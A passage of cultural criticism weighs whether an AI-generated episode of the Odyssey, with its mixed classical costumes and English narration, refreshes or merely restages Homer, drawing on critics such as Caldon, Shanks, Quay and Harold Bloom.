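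Caldon's phrase "cyclical mythmaking" fits the episode's costumes better than its plot. The episode combines classical armour, Roman-looking ships and a British narrator. No one people ever had that mixture, but it is roughly how a European or American raised on epic films imagines the ancient world. In *Christopher Nolan’s Odyssey*, Shanks distinguishes retellings that refresh a story from those that merely restage it, "sealing it into heritage and spectacle". A program that learns from old pictures will tend to produce the second kind unless somebody directs it otherwise.

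### Can a generated film preserve a tradition?

The fullest conservative objection to an AI *Odyssey* came from Quay, writing in the Daily Wire a week after the pledge. Quay expected the film to be technically possible but thought it would be "the abolition of art itself". If anyone can generate the exact film they want, Quay argues, films will no longer come from a shared culture or shape one, and audiences will become more isolated. Caldon, who otherwise has little in common with the Daily Wire, fears the same thing. Quay also predicted that AI versions would not bring people together, "not even to hate them". Episode 1 doesn't fit this prediction well, because everyone saw the same seven minutes and many people were united in hating it.

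Den of Geek appeals to Harold Bloom, a critic who championed the Western canon and thought error was essential to it. In his theory, strong poets misread earlier poets and make something new out of the mistake. The Roman-looking ships in Episode 1 are hard to see as this kind of mistake, because someone would first have to read Homer on ships and then disagree with him.

No one seems to have argued in print that a generated film could preserve the tradition, but the case can be made. The singers behind the *Odyssey* also worked from a stock of ready-made parts, and no single author owned the result. The comparison is limited, because a singer knew the whole story and could see when his listeners were bored. A better argument is that Greek filmmakers who could never afford a production like Nolan's could generate the images cheaply and have Greek actors record Homer's own lines. That would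 be one answer to Kalimniou's question, and closer to Carter's proposal than Wonder Studios' English script was.
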